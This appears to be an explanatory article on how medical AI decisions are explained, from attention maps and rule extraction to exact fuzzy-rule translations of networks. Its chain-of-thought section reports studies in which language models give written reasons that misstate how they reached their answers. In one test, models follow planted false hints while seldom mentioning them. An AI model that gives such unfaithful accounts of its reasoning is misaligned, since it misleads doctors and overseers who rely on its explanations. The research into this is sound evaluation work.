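Researchers can test whether a map shows what drives the answer by hiding parts of the image and seeing what changes. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) reports this test on vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. The researchers covered each of 256 squares of an X-ray in turn and compared the effect on the answer with the model's attention, the weight it gives to each part of the image. For three versions of MedGemma, a medical model from Google, the squares with more attention tended to matter slightly less, with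 correlations between −0.05 and −0.17. Another model, LLaVA-RAD, had a positive correlation, but 99.1% of its answers were the same without the image.

The paper also reports that no map of a vision-language model had more than 22% of its total inside the radiologists' outlines. An ordinary X-ray classifier that served as a positive control reached only 21%, so the low figure is only weak evidence against the maps. The results from covering squares are more informative, although on a second dataset the correlations for MedGemma were close to zero instead of negative. Covering part of an image can distort a test, because a grey square is unlike anything in a normal scan. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, discusses this problem and replacements that look more like real tissue. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a review of 124 medical imaging studies, found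 that standard ways to evaluate explanations remain scarce.

### When the model writes out its reasons

Language models that diagnose can produce a much more readable explanation than a coloured map. Before the answer, they often write a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought. These steps can include how findings combine, for example that fever and low oxygen together suggest pneumonia. But the network generates this text too, and the text may leave out what determined the answer.

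*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that it added 36 and 59 by combining ordinary addition with something like a memorised table of approximate sums. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one. Barez and colleagues also used a language model to classify 1,000 papers about chains of thought. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 relied on the chain as an account of how the model reached its answer.

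Most of the tests on medical questions have changed the input and checked whether the answer changed. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 multiple-choice questions from a medical exam dataset. Each model had to support up to five reasoning steps with exact quotations from the question. The researchers then blanked out the evidence for one step at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

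Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test with six other models and 150 questions. Removing clinical concepts that a model had cited changed its answer 23.3% of the time. In one example, GPT-4o-mini cited a newborn's unusual facial features and heart defect as reasons to suspect DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder. Removing the heart defect changed the answer, but removing the cleft palate and small jaw did not.

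These percentages are lower bounds on how many of the stated reasons matter, as Afolabi and colleagues say of theirs, because removing a reason that matters doesn't always change the answer. The network that needs either fever or low oxygen uses both findings, but when both are present, removing one changes nothing. A doctor with three good reasons to diagnose pneumonia would also keep the diagnosis after losing one. However, chance may have raised the percentages. In repeated runs with nothing removed, the models that Bolla and colleagues tested gave the same answer between 73% and 96% of the time, so some of the changes may have had nothing to do with the missing concept. This could also help to explain why removals changed wrong answers more often than right ones (39.8% against 21.2%), since a model's wrong answers probably vary more between runs.

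*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) changed details in medical questions instead of removing them. When "acute" became "chronic" in a question about preventing mountain sickness, Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about acute mountain sickness and recommended the same drug. Across eleven open models, in 72.9% of such edits the reasoning did not mention the new detail and the answer stayed the same. Keeping the answer was usually reasonable, since two clinicians checked 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5%. Good reasoning also needn't mention a detail that makes no difference. More tellingly, corrupting the written steps typically left accuracy unchanged, as did asking for the answer without any steps. The models apparently didn't need their written reasoning for these questions. However, most of the models were small, and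 harder cases may require it.

The clearest evidence comes from tests in which researchers planted the cause of a model's answer. Afolabi and colleagues added a false hint to each question, such as "The correct answer is option B." The three models chose the hinted option in 74–85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. A doctor reading an explanation that left out the hint would have seen medical arguments for a wrong answer and no sign that the hint had influenced it. A mistaken diagnosis in a referral letter might have the same effect as the hint.

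The models did well on another test, in which they did not start to prefer option B when it was the correct answer to every example question. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning that hint tests can exaggerate how unfaithful the reasoning is. Newer models have replaced the three that Afolabi and colleagues tested, and *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that the study used only multiple-choice questions, which are quite unlike a consultation. The exact percentages may not apply to newer models or to consultations, but they are a good reason not to accept a written explanation as a record of how the model reached its diagnosis.

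### Finding faults with an incomplete explanation

An explanation can be useful without fully describing the model. Someone looking for faults needs only a lead they can check. The saliency maps that highlighted text markers on COVID-19 X-rays did not explain how those networks worked, but they suggested an obvious experiment, which is to cover the marker and see whether the diagnosis changes. If it doesn't, the lead was false, and ruling it out took only a few minutes.

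SHAP might well have exposed the asthma problem in the pneumonia network. It scores every finding, so nobody has to suspect asthma beforehand. The average score for asthma among patients who had it would probably have been negative, which would have raised the same question for the doctors as the rule did. The effect might have been harder to spot if SHAP had split the score between asthma and related findings.

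The same applies to the reasons a model writes for its answers. Barez and colleagues recommend that people keep using them for communication and for monitoring models, but verify them before relying on them as explanations. If a model's reasoning mentions the patient's postcode, that is worth investigating even if the rest is unfaithful. A doctor can also test a stated reason by changing the finding it cites and asking the model again, ideally several times.

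An explanation that looks normal is much weaker evidence, because these methods can miss a fault altogether. Some faults are also easier to find without them. Chapagai and colleagues tested a convolutional network that detected 42.4% of cases of fluid in the lungs at the NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford. It still ranked the Stanford X-rays well, but the threshold set on NIH images was wrong for them. Counting the missed cases in a local sample would have revealed this without any maps.

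## How are fuzzy rules extracted from a trained network?

If-then rules can show how findings combine, which SHAP scores don't, and a set of rules can cover every patient instead of just one. Rule extraction derives such a set from a trained network, usually as a surrogate. Most of the research concerns crisp rules. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviewed 89 papers on crisp methods, the earliest from 1988, and found that most of the methods suit networks with few layers. The fuzzy methods for deep networks are newer and are based heavily on the crisp ones.

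### Inside the network or outside it

A decompositional method finds rules for when each unit in the network is active, then combines these into rules that link inputs to outputs. A pedagogical method learns rules from the network's inputs and outputs alone. An eclectic method uses some information from inside the network, but its rules link inputs directly to outputs.

In the earlier network with three ReLU units, suppose again that a score of 5 or more counts as high risk. One rule that holds for its hidden units is "If h₁ is at least 1 and h₃ is at least 3, then risk is high", because 2h₁ + h₃ is then at least 5. No doctor can use a rule about h₁ and h₃, so a decompositional method has to replace them with the patient's findings. The first condition is easy, since h₁ reaches 1 at 39 °C. The second depends on a weighted sum of fever and oxygen deficit, which no single threshold can express.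 The method might replace it with three rules:

- temperature at least 39 °C and saturation at most 89%
- temperature at least 40 °C and saturation at most 91%
- temperature at least 41 °C and saturation at most 93%

The single rule about hidden units has become three rules about patients, and these still do not cover someone with readings of 39.5 °C and 90%, who meets both original conditions.

A pedagogical method extracts rules from the network's inputs and outputs and ignores the hidden units. For example, it might run the network on data from 10,000 patients, record which ones the network rates as high risk, and fit a decision tree to those ratings. The tree splits the cases by one threshold at a time, and each path through it is a crisp rule. This works for a network of any depth and needs no access to the weights.

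*NeuroRule* (2026) describes a method that also learns from the network's answers, evolving crisp rule sets to imitate the network, with brevity as a second goal. If the original training data are not available, the method can run the network on invented patients instead, which would suit a hospital that bought a network without the patient records used to train it. As with SHAP, though, invented patients can be unrealistic, and rules that fit them may be wrong for real ones.

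### DeepRED, REM-D and ECLAIRE

DeepRED (2016) was one of the first decompositional methods for networks with several hidden layers. It learns decision trees that predict the network's answer from the last hidden layer, replaces each condition with rules about the previous layer, and repeats this until it reaches the inputs. The number of rules can grow very quickly. A rule with three conditions, each replaced by ten rules, produces 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations, and other rules and layers add more. REM-D (2021) uses a better tree learner and makes each replacement as soon as it can, but its running time still grows exponentially.

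*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) introduces ECLAIRE, a method that avoids this growth by replacing a whole antecedent at once. For each hidden layer, ECLAIRE first learns rules that predict the network's answer from that layer's activations. Suppose one of these rules is "if h₁ is at least 1 and h₃ is at least 3, then risk is high". ECLAIRE marks every training patient who meets this condition, learns threshold rules on temperature and saturation that pick out those patients, and gives the new rules the same conclusion. It does this for every antecedent in every layer and pools the resulting rules. A new patient gets the majority answer of the rules that apply, or a default answer if none does.

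Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested the methods on several kinds of data. In an artificial task called XOR, each case is a set of ten random numbers between 0 and 1, and the answer is "yes" if exactly one of the first two rounds to 1. The breast cancer task is to predict a tumour subtype from gene activity. MAGIC and MiniBooNE come from particle physics, and the last task is to recognise letters. The table gives each method's fidelity, with the number of rules in brackets. The pedagogical method is a decision tree fitted to the network's answers.

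| Task | Pedagogical tree | REM-D | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 53.0% (1) | 88.2% (3,337) | 91.4% (87) |
| Breast cancer | 93.0% (22) | 92.3% (1,573) | 94.7% (48) |
| MAGIC | 85.4% (58) | 81.1% (3,617) | 87.4% (396) |
| MiniBooNE | 94.1% (151) | 87.3% (1,183) | 94.6% (1,485) |
| Letters | 60.3% (468) | 4.0% (13,144) | 55.7% (1,219) |

ECLAIRE clearly outperformed REM-D and a version of DeepRED that produced 4,141 rules for the breast cancer network. Looking inside the network gave it a large advantage over the pedagogical tree on XOR, where neither of the two relevant inputs predicts the answer by itself, so a tree that tests one input at a time has no useful first test. On the other four tasks, ECLAIRE's fidelity was at most two percentage points higher than the tree's, and on letters it was lower. It also needed two to ten times as many rules. For a network that takes ordinary clinical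 measurements, the simpler tree method would be a sensible first attempt.

*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) goes further and calls the gap in fidelity irreducible whenever symbolic rules approximate a continuous network that has already been trained. That is a fair description of methods that fit trees to a sample of cases, but it is too strong for a small ReLU network, since the seven formulas in the earlier table reproduced one exactly.

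### From attributions to fuzzy rules

Aghaeipoor, Sabokrou and Fernández (2023), in *Fuzzy Rule-Based Explainer Systems for Deep Neural Networks*, wanted rules that use words instead of thresholds. Earlier fuzzy methods had mostly dealt with shallow networks like Hayashi's, and they knew of none for deep ones. They also wanted to use information from inside the network without going through it neuron by neuron. To do this, they started from attributions, which makes the method eclectic. Software can compute attributions quickly by passing gradients or similar quantities back through the network.

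The first step is to train the network and compute an attribution for every feature of every training case. The researchers tried three attribution methods: integrated gradients, a gradient-based version of SHAP, and DeepLIFT, which compares activations with those for a reference input. They also tried two ways of combining the three.

In the second step, the algorithm defines the labels by covering each feature's range with evenly spaced triangular fuzzy sets. If there are three sets and the feature is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, "low", "medium" and "high" peak at 0, 0.5 and 1. If the temperatures in the data range from 35 °C to 41 °C, "high" peaks at 41 °C, and 38 °C is entirely "medium".

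Next, the algorithm writes up to three candidate rules for each training case, one using the case's top feature, one using its top two and one using its top three. Each feature gets the label that fits it best. For example, suppose a patient with pneumonia has a rescaled temperature of 0.9 and a rescaled saturation of 0.1. The temperature is high to degree 0.8 and medium to degree 0.2, so it gets the label "high". The saturation is low to degree 0.8 and gets "low". If the attributions rank temperature first, saturation second and breathing rate third, and breathing rate is high, the algorithm writes the three rules in this table, where the totals are invented.

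| Antecedent of the rule for pneumonia | Total for | Total against | Weight | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature is high | 30 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Temperature is high and saturation is low | 18 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Temperature is high, saturation is low and breathing rate is high | 8.5 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.85 |

The "total for" adds up the rule's firing strengths over all training cases with pneumonia, and the "total against" does so over all other cases. Members of rare classes count for more. If 100 patients have pneumonia and 900 don't, each patient with pneumonia counts nine times. The algorithm then computes

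weight = (total for − total against) / (total for + total against)

confidence = total for / (total for + total against)

The weight is always twice the confidence minus 1, so the two measures rank rules in the same order.

Different patients can produce rules with the same conditions but different conclusions. The algorithm keeps the one with the highest weight, then deletes any rule whose weight is not above 0. Next, it prunes a rule if a shorter rule for the same class uses a subset of its conditions and is at least as confident. In the table, this removes the rule with three conditions, because the rule with two is shorter and more confident. The rule about temperature alone stays at this step because no shorter rule exists. Finally, the algorithm sorts the remaining rules for each class by confidence and keeps only a top share, usually less than half, so it might well drop the temperature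 rule. Selecting rules separately for each class ensures that a rare disease doesn't lose all its rules.

For a new patient, the algorithm multiplies each rule's firing strength by its weight and adopts the conclusion of the rule with the highest score. If the patient has the same readings, the rule with two conditions fires at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and scores 0.64 × 0.8 = 0.512. A rule for "no pneumonia" that fires at 0.7 but has a weight of 0.6 scores lower, at 0.42. The explanation is therefore a single sentence, but it doesn't show how close the other rule's score was.

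Aghaeipoor and colleagues tested this on the same tasks as ECLAIRE, with newly trained networks. On XOR, the version with DeepLIFT had 96.5% accuracy and 93% fidelity. One of its rule sets had five rules. Three described the true pattern in the first two numbers, and the other two were less precise and had lower confidence. On the breast cancer task, about 30 rules with roughly two conditions each were enough, and they used an average of 10.2 of the 1,000 gene features. On the physics task MiniBooNE, the rules used 18.3 of 50 features. The fuzzy rule sets were mostly smaller than ECLAIRE's, with fidelity in a similar range.

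### What the network contributes to the rules

According to the published algorithm, the class in each rule comes from the recorded diagnosis, not the network's output. The totals for and against also use the recorded diagnoses, and the labels depend only on the range of the data. The network therefore contributes only the ranking of the features. ECLAIRE and the pedagogical tree, by contrast, learn from the network's output.

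If the network gets 98% of the training cases right, its answers match the recorded diagnoses in those cases, and it makes no difference which of the two the rules are learned from. But a doctor or engineer would most like an explanation of the other 2%. Rules learned from the records may give the correct diagnosis for such a patient, with a sensible reason, and so hide the network's mistake.

The results on XOR fit this description. The rules gave the right answer in 96.5% of cases but matched the network in only 93%. XOR has two possible answers, so whenever the rules and the network disagreed, exactly one of them was right. They disagreed in 7% of cases, and the rules were wrong in only 3.5% of all cases, so the rules were right in at least half of the disagreements. Being right where the network is wrong makes the rules a better classifier but a worse account of the network. The figures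 alone don't prove that the recorded labels were responsible, since ECLAIRE's rules were also slightly more accurate than faithful to the network on this task (91.8% against 91.4%).

The network may still contribute by choosing the features. When Aghaeipoor and colleagues gave a standard fuzzy rule learner all the features, it did much worse on XOR and on the breast cancer data. However, they didn't try the same procedure with features chosen by an ordinary statistical method, so it is unclear how much of the improvement required a deep network. Writing and weighting the rules using the network's answers instead of the recorded diagnoses would tie them more closely to the network.

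### Rules mined from many cases

*Fuzzy Rules for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions (FuzRED)* also starts from attributions but chooses one shortlist of features, often 20, for the whole dataset. To choose them, it combines each feature's SHAP values across cases in one of six ways, such as taking their average size or counting how often the feature is among the most important.

FuzRED also derives the labels from the data. For each feature, it fits a mixture of bell curves to the observed values, usually two or three curves with names such as "low", "medium" and "high". Each curve defines a fuzzy set, and a value's degree of membership in that set is the probability that it belongs to the curve. The boundaries between sets can be very sharp. In a collection of emails, for example, 12 occurrences of the word "george" are entirely "medium" and 14 are entirely "high".

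FuzRED then looks for fuzzy association rules. Association rules were first used on shopping data, with rules such as "If a customer buys bread and butter, then the customer also buys milk". The confidence of a rule is the total degree to which cases fit both its conditions and its conclusion, divided by the total degree to which they fit its conditions. The search typically finds thousands of rules with up to three conditions. To shorten the list, FuzRED sorts the rules by confidence, takes the first, removes the cases it applies to, and repeats this with the next until it runs out of cases or rules.

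Its three tests, none of them medical, used networks to filter spam, detect fraudulent web links and steer a simulated robot. One of the spam rules was "If the frequency of 'george' is high, then the email is not spam", with a confidence of 1. The rule makes sense because the legitimate emails came from staff at Hewlett-Packard, including a George Forman. If the network relied on the name, it had learned a shortcut much like the text markers on the COVID-19 X-rays, and the filter would work less well for people with no George among their contacts.

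The rule alone doesn't prove that the network relied on the name, because the pattern was also in the emails. The SHAP values are better evidence, since they put the word among the influential features. For a rule set as a whole, the paper reports coverage instead of fidelity. With one setting, 96 rules covered 92% of the test emails. Coverage is a weaker measure than fidelity, because an email counts as covered if one rule fits it, even if another rule points to the opposite answer.

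The robot test is more convincing because the conclusions of its rules are the network's own actions. The robot had to reach a red, a blue and a yellow box in that order. The rules showed that the robot always turned left to look for the red or blue box and right to look for the yellow one, although nobody had programmed it to do so.

Some of the rules are only superficially readable. One rule for harmless links requires the share of external redirections to be both low and high. The fuzzy arithmetic allows this because the two sets overlap, but most readers would take the rule for a mistake. FuzRED explained the spam filter in 54 seconds, while Anchors took 16.1 hours, although Anchors appeared to use only one processor core. FuzRED's developers warn that the search could become unmanageable with hundreds of important features, and that images would first need to be converted into suitable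 features.

### One sentence for one patient

*Interpretable Diagnostics with SHAP-Rule* (Khalyasmaa, Matrenin and Eroshenko, 2025) translates the SHAP values for each case into one fuzzy sentence instead of producing a rule set. SHAP-Rule ranks the features by absolute SHAP value and keeps the largest until they make up a set share of the total. In the published examples the share was 80%, with a maximum of four features. Each selected feature's value gets one of up to seven labels, from "extremely low" to "extremely high". The labels depend on how the training data are distributed, and membership in "average" is highest at the median. The conclusion of the sentence is the model's prediction.

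For one person in a diabetes dataset, the rule's antecedent was that glucose is above average, the number of pregnancies is above average and body mass index is below average. The SHAP values for these features were −0.582, −0.119 and +0.109, so body mass index pushed the prediction in the opposite direction from the other two. The rule joins all three with "and", as if a low body mass index were another reason for the same conclusion. A list of signed SHAP values is harder to read, but it would not have misled a doctor on this point.

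Khalyasmaa and colleagues report a fidelity close to 100%, but this is less impressive than it sounds because each fuzzy sentence copies the model's prediction for the case it describes, so the two always match. The figure also leaves out cases that fit their labels poorly. The method was tested on ensembles of decision trees, not deep networks, although it could use SHAP values from either. Ten specialists in each of three fields rated the explanations for simplicity and speed of understanding. They preferred the fuzzy sentences to lists of SHAP values, but rated them about the same as the crisp rules of Anchors, with no significant difference. The benefit in this small survey may therefore have come more from the if-then form than from the fuzzy words.

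### Imitating the last stage of an image classifier

These methods need inputs with names, which pixels don't have. Klimo and Králik (2024), in *Fuzzy Logic Function as a Post-hoc Explanator of the Nonlinear Classifier*, therefore split an image network into two parts. They kept the convolutional part, which turns the image into a list of features, unchanged. They built a fuzzy imitation only of the final part, which turns the features into a class.

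The imitation starts from a score for how important each feature was to the network's answer, and rescales these scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. A feature that scores above two-thirds "must be present", one that scores below one-third "must be absent", and the imitation ignores those in between. The patterns found this way in the training images become the "if" parts (antecedents) of rules for the classes. For a new image, Zadeh's minimum gives each rule's firing strength, and the rule that fires most strongly gives the class.

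When DeconvNet was used to score importance, the fuzzy rules gave the same answer as the network for every test image of handwritten digits and clothing. When raw feature values were used instead, they matched the network on 99.2% of the digits and 91.8% of the clothing. In *Towards Explainable Pattern Recognition*, a doctoral thesis from the same university, Kopčan (2023) found a much larger gap on ImageNet, a big collection of photographs. For the DenseNet121 network, the rules matched 100% of the time with gradients as importance scores and about 40% with raw features.

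The gap probably arises because the importance scores already contain the network's answer. Kopčan's procedure derives the scores from the network's prediction and then feeds them to the fuzzy rules. DenseNet121 ends in a single layer of weighted sums, so the gradient of a class's score with respect to a feature is the weight between them, which is the same for every image. If the network predicts "cat", the fuzzy model receives the weights for "cat" and only has to recognise them, so two very different photographs of a cat would get the same explanation. Kopčan's measurements support this reading, since the patterns for images in the same class agreed on all 1,024 features.

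The 40% figure is more informative because raw features don't reveal the answer in this way. An ordinary decision tree reached 63% with the same features, but Kopčan considered the fuzzy model superior because it did better with the gradients.

The rules were also long. For DenseNet121 with gradients, they required on average about 11 features to be present and 774 to be absent. Stricter limits reduced these averages to about 2 and 22, with a fidelity of 99.1%. But the features in even the short rules have no names, and Klimo and Králik acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete without an account of the features.

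To help with this, Kopčan built a tool in which the user moves a slider to change a feature and a second network redraws the image to match. For one handwritten digit, the two most relevant features were 71 and 2, and moving their sliders changed the digit's shape. A radiologist could explore a chest X-ray network in the same way, and might recognise a feature as fluid around the lung or see a change that has no name.

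## Can a trained network be rewritten exactly as fuzzy rules?

ECLAIRE's rules sometimes gave different outputs from the network they came from. Other researchers have looked for rules that always match the network. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) defines a rule as applying to a network only if it holds for every possible input, not just the tested ones. The rule "If temperature is at least 39 °C and saturation is at most 90%, then risk is high" meets this standard for the earlier network with three ReLU units, but it covers only some patients. An exact translation needs rules that together reproduce every output.

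One kind of network, the radial basis network, is easy to rewrite exactly as fuzzy rules. Each unit compares a patient with a stored typical case, and its output falls along a bell curve as the difference grows. A bell curve in two measurements is the product of two separate bell curves, because e^−(x² + y²) = e^−x² × e^−y². The unit is therefore a fuzzy rule with two conditions, using the product for "and". According to *From Shallow to Deep Interactions Between Knowledge Representation, Reasoning and Machine Learning* (2019), this equivalence between radial basis networks and fuzzy systems dates from 1993 and holds under certain conditions.

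Ordinary units are harder to translate because they add up their inputs before applying a curve. In *Are artificial neural networks black boxes?* (1997), Benítez, Castro and Requena proved that a network with one hidden layer of logistic units equals a set of fuzzy rules, with one rule per hidden unit. They wrote that, thanks to this interpretation, networks "will no longer be seen as black boxes".

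### From a sum to a rule

The proof is short if one thinks in odds. The odds of a degree a are a/(1 − a), so a degree of 0.9 has odds of 9. For the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the odds are eᶻ. Since eᵘ⁺ᵛ = eᵘ × eᵛ, adding u and v multiplies the odds. If a = σ(u) and b = σ(v), turning the multiplied odds back into a degree gives

σ(u + v) = a ∗ b = ab / [(1 − a)(1 − b) + ab]

The operation ∗ is the "interactive or", or i-or. It works for any number of terms, so a logistic unit with weights w₁ to wₙ and bias c outputs

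σ(w₁x₁) ∗ σ(w₂x₂) ∗ … ∗ σ(wₙxₙ) ∗ σ(c)

Each term except the last depends on a single input and lies between 0 and 1, so it can serve as the membership function of a fuzzy set. This makes the unit a rule with one condition per input, plus a constant for the bias.

As an example with invented weights, suppose a hidden unit computes h₁ = σ(1.1f + 0.55d − 4.4), where f is again the fever in degrees above 37 °C and d is the oxygen deficit in percentage points below 96%. For a patient with a temperature of 39 °C and an oxygen saturation of 90%, the fever condition holds to degree σ(2.2) = 0.90, the oxygen condition holds to degree σ(3.3) = 0.96, and the bias contributes σ(−4.4) = 0.012. The odds for these three values are about 9, 27 and 0.0123. Multiplying them gives odds of about 3, which correspond to a degree of 0.75. The unit itself adds 2.2 + 3.3 − 4.4 = 1.1 and outputs σ(1.1), which is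 also 0.75.

The weights of the output layer become the conclusions of the rules. Suppose the network has a second hidden unit, h₂ = σ(2.2f − 1.1d), and its risk score is 80h₁ − 10h₂. The first rule then concludes 80 and the second −10. For this patient the second rule fires at 0.10, so the score is 0.75 × 80 − 0.10 × 10 = 59. This score is a sum of the rules' contributions, whereas Takagi-Sugeno-Kang rules usually take a weighted average. A doctor might find the second conclusion odd, because a risk of −10 makes sense only as a correction to the first.

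### Neither "and" nor "or"

Despite its name, the interactive or behaves unlike an ordinary "or". The table compares it with the usual fuzzy versions of both words.

| Degrees | "And" (minimum) | "Or" (maximum) | Interactive or |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.22 |

The operation pools evidence, much as a doctor becomes surer when two independent tests agree and stays undecided when they conflict. Two conditions that each hold to degree 0.9 strengthen each other, while degrees of 0.9 and 0.1 cancel out. A degree of 0.5 has no effect.

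Mantas, Puche and Mantas (2006), in *Extraction of similarity based fuzzy rules from artificial neural networks*, explain the interactive or with the example of rating a car. With "and", one bad feature ruins the rating however good the others are, while with "or", one good feature is enough to save it. The interactive or lets good and bad features compensate for each other. It acts as a kind of "and" among degrees below 0.5 and a kind of "or" among those above. They call it the symmetric sum and trace it to a 1979 paper, which predates its use for explaining networks.

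This pooling is a sensible way to weigh symptoms, but it changes what a degree means. A condition that holds to degree 0.1 is slightly true in an ordinary fuzzy rule, but under the interactive or it is strong evidence against the conclusion. Someone who reads the connective as an ordinary "and" or "or" will misjudge how the rule treats patients with mixed findings.

### Where the words come from

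The conditions still need labels, which Benítez and colleagues base on the point where a condition holds to degree 0.9. Since σ(2.2) is about 0.9, a condition σ(wx) reaches this level at x = 2.2/w and is labelled "x is greater than about 2.2/w". For the first hidden unit, this gives a fever of more than about 2.2/1.1 = 2 degrees and an oxygen deficit of more than about 2.2/0.55 = 4 points. The rule is then "If temperature is greater than about 39 °C, i-or saturation is less than about 92%, then add 80." A negative weight reverses the inequality, so the oxygen condition in the second rule becomes "saturation is greater than about 98%".

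These clinical-looking labels depend on where the temperature scale starts. At 37 °C, f is 0, so the logistic function gives 0.5 and the patient has a "temperature greater than about 39 °C" to degree 0.5. If the same unit took the temperature in plain degrees Celsius, with its bias adjusted to give identical outputs, its weight would still be 1.1 but the label would be "greater than about 2 °C", which every living patient would satisfy almost completely. If the designers had instead rescaled temperatures so that 35–41 °C ran from 0 to 1, the weight would be 6.6 and the label would be "greater than about 37 °C". All three versions give every patient the same output, even though the temperatures in their labels differ.

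The threshold in a label can also lie outside the range of its input. The second stage of the earlier concept bottleneck for chest X-rays is a single logistic unit, with weights of 4 for consolidation, 2 for fluid and −2 for an enlarged heart. The translation turns this unit into one rule with the conditions "consolidation is greater than about 0.55", "fluid is greater than about 1.1" and "enlarged heart is less than about −1.1". The score for each finding runs from 0 to 1, so no patient can reach the last two thresholds, even though both findings affect the diagnosis.

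Castro, Mantas and Benítez (2002) addressed this fault in *Interpretation of artificial neural networks by means of fuzzy rules*. They joined the conditions with a new operator, so the labels could fit each input's range while the rules still matched the network exactly. They also analysed the role of the biases and extended the method to networks with two or more hidden layers.

There is more than one way to make labels fit. For fluid, one could measure the score from the middle of its range and make the membership function three times as steep, giving σ(6 × (fluid − 0.5)). The label then becomes "fluid is greater than about 0.87", which some patients satisfy. To keep the output unchanged, the operator has to take the cube root of this condition's odds before multiplying, and the bias has to change to offset the shift. These changes improve the label but make the operator even harder to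 explain to a doctor.

Duch (2004), in *Uncertainty of data, fuzzy membership functions, and multi-layer perceptrons*, objected that the 1997 translation doesn't show why logistic curves should matter. Duch derived them from measurement errors. Suppose a thermometer's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C. If it reads 38.8 °C, the chance that the true temperature is above 38.5 °C is about 84%, and a logistic function with the right steepness gives 85%. A logistic unit with one input can therefore represent a crisp rule applied to an uncertain reading.

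This gives the degrees a clearer meaning than the 2.2 convention does, but training doesn't fit the weights to a thermometer's precision. On this reading, the weight of 1.1 in the example would imply a thermometer error with a standard deviation of about 1.5 °C, which is too large for hospital use.

### Diabetes in two rules

Mantas and colleagues wanted a translation with fewer conditions. Theirs turns a network that gives yes-or-no answers into two rules, one for each answer. Each rule has one condition per hidden unit and one for the bias. The condition for a hidden unit compares all the patient's measurements with all of that unit's weights, rather than testing a single measurement. The comparison uses the cosine of the angle between these two lists of numbers. The cosine is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

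They tested this on 768 people, some of whom had diabetes. The eight inputs included blood glucose, serum insulin, body mass index and age. A network with two hidden units, trained on 576 of the people, was right for 80.21% of the other 192. Its rule for diabetes had three conditions:

- similarity to w₁ is approximately larger than −0.2
- similarity to w₂ is approximately smaller than −0.18
- −0.5 is approximately larger than 0

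Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two hidden units. The third condition, the network's bias, is almost entirely false for everyone and so makes "no diabetes" the default answer. Mantas and colleagues added the subscripts "OR" and "AND" to the words "larger" and "smaller" because the words have their intended meaning only inside this operator.

Glucose does not appear in the rule. To find out what the network had learned, the researchers examined the weights that were large and differed between the two units. They concluded that the first unit represents a typical person with diabetes, who has high glucose, a high body mass index and a high score for family history, and that the second represents someone without diabetes, who is young and has high insulin.

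That summary is plausible, but the weights were available before the translation. It is also incomplete, because the three weights that describe the person with diabetes (12.8, 9.3 and 5.8) account for only about 57% of the squared length of w₁.

The threshold of −0.2 is also partly arbitrary, because it depends on a constant k that controls how sharply the two rules switch over. Mantas and colleagues set k to 50. By their formula, raising it to 500 would move the threshold to about −0.3. No diagnosis would change, because the sign of the combined output is the same for any positive k.

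### A rule for every combination

Kolman and Margaliot (2005), in *Are artificial neural networks white boxes?*, avoided the unfamiliar connective. Their all-permutations rule base has one rule for each combination of hidden units being high or low, and it is mathematically equivalent to a standard feedforward network. The idea can be checked on the example network, where the patient at 39 °C and 90% has h₁ = 0.75 and h₂ = 0.10. Let h₁ be "high" to degree 0.75 and "low" to degree 0.25, and treat h₂ in the same way. With the product for "and", the four rules are:

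| First unit | Second unit | Conclusion | Fires at |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | 80 − 10 = 70 | 0.075 |
| high | low | 80 | 0.675 |
| low | high | −10 | 0.025 |
| low | low | 0 | 0.225 |

The firing strengths add up to 1, and the weighted average of the conclusions is 5.25 + 54 − 0.25 + 0 = 59, the same score as before. This works for any patient because the rules with "h₁ is high" always have a total firing strength of h₁, so the 80 points add exactly 80h₁ to the score.

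The connective is now an ordinary "and", but a network with m hidden units produces 2ᵐ rules, or 1,024 for 10 units, about a million for 20 and about 10³⁰ for 100. Mantas and colleagues considered the result too complex to learn much from.

The pneumonia network described earlier had eight hidden units. If these were all logistic and the network had one input for each of the 46 findings, the three translations would compare as follows, leaving out the biases.

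| Translation | Rules | Conditions per rule | Total conditions | Subject of each condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benítez and colleagues | 8 | 46 | 368 | one finding |
| Mantas and colleagues | 2 | 8 | 16 | similarity to a list of weights |
| Kolman and Margaliot | 256 | 8 | 2,048 | a weighted sum of findings |

The translation with the fewest conditions leaves the most calculation hidden inside each one. Only the first translation has conditions about single findings, and a doctor would have to combine 46 of them to work out how strongly one rule fires. A history of asthma would appear in all eight rules, perhaps raising the risk in some and lowering it in others, so no single rule would give the overall effect of asthma, whereas the crisp asthma rule did.

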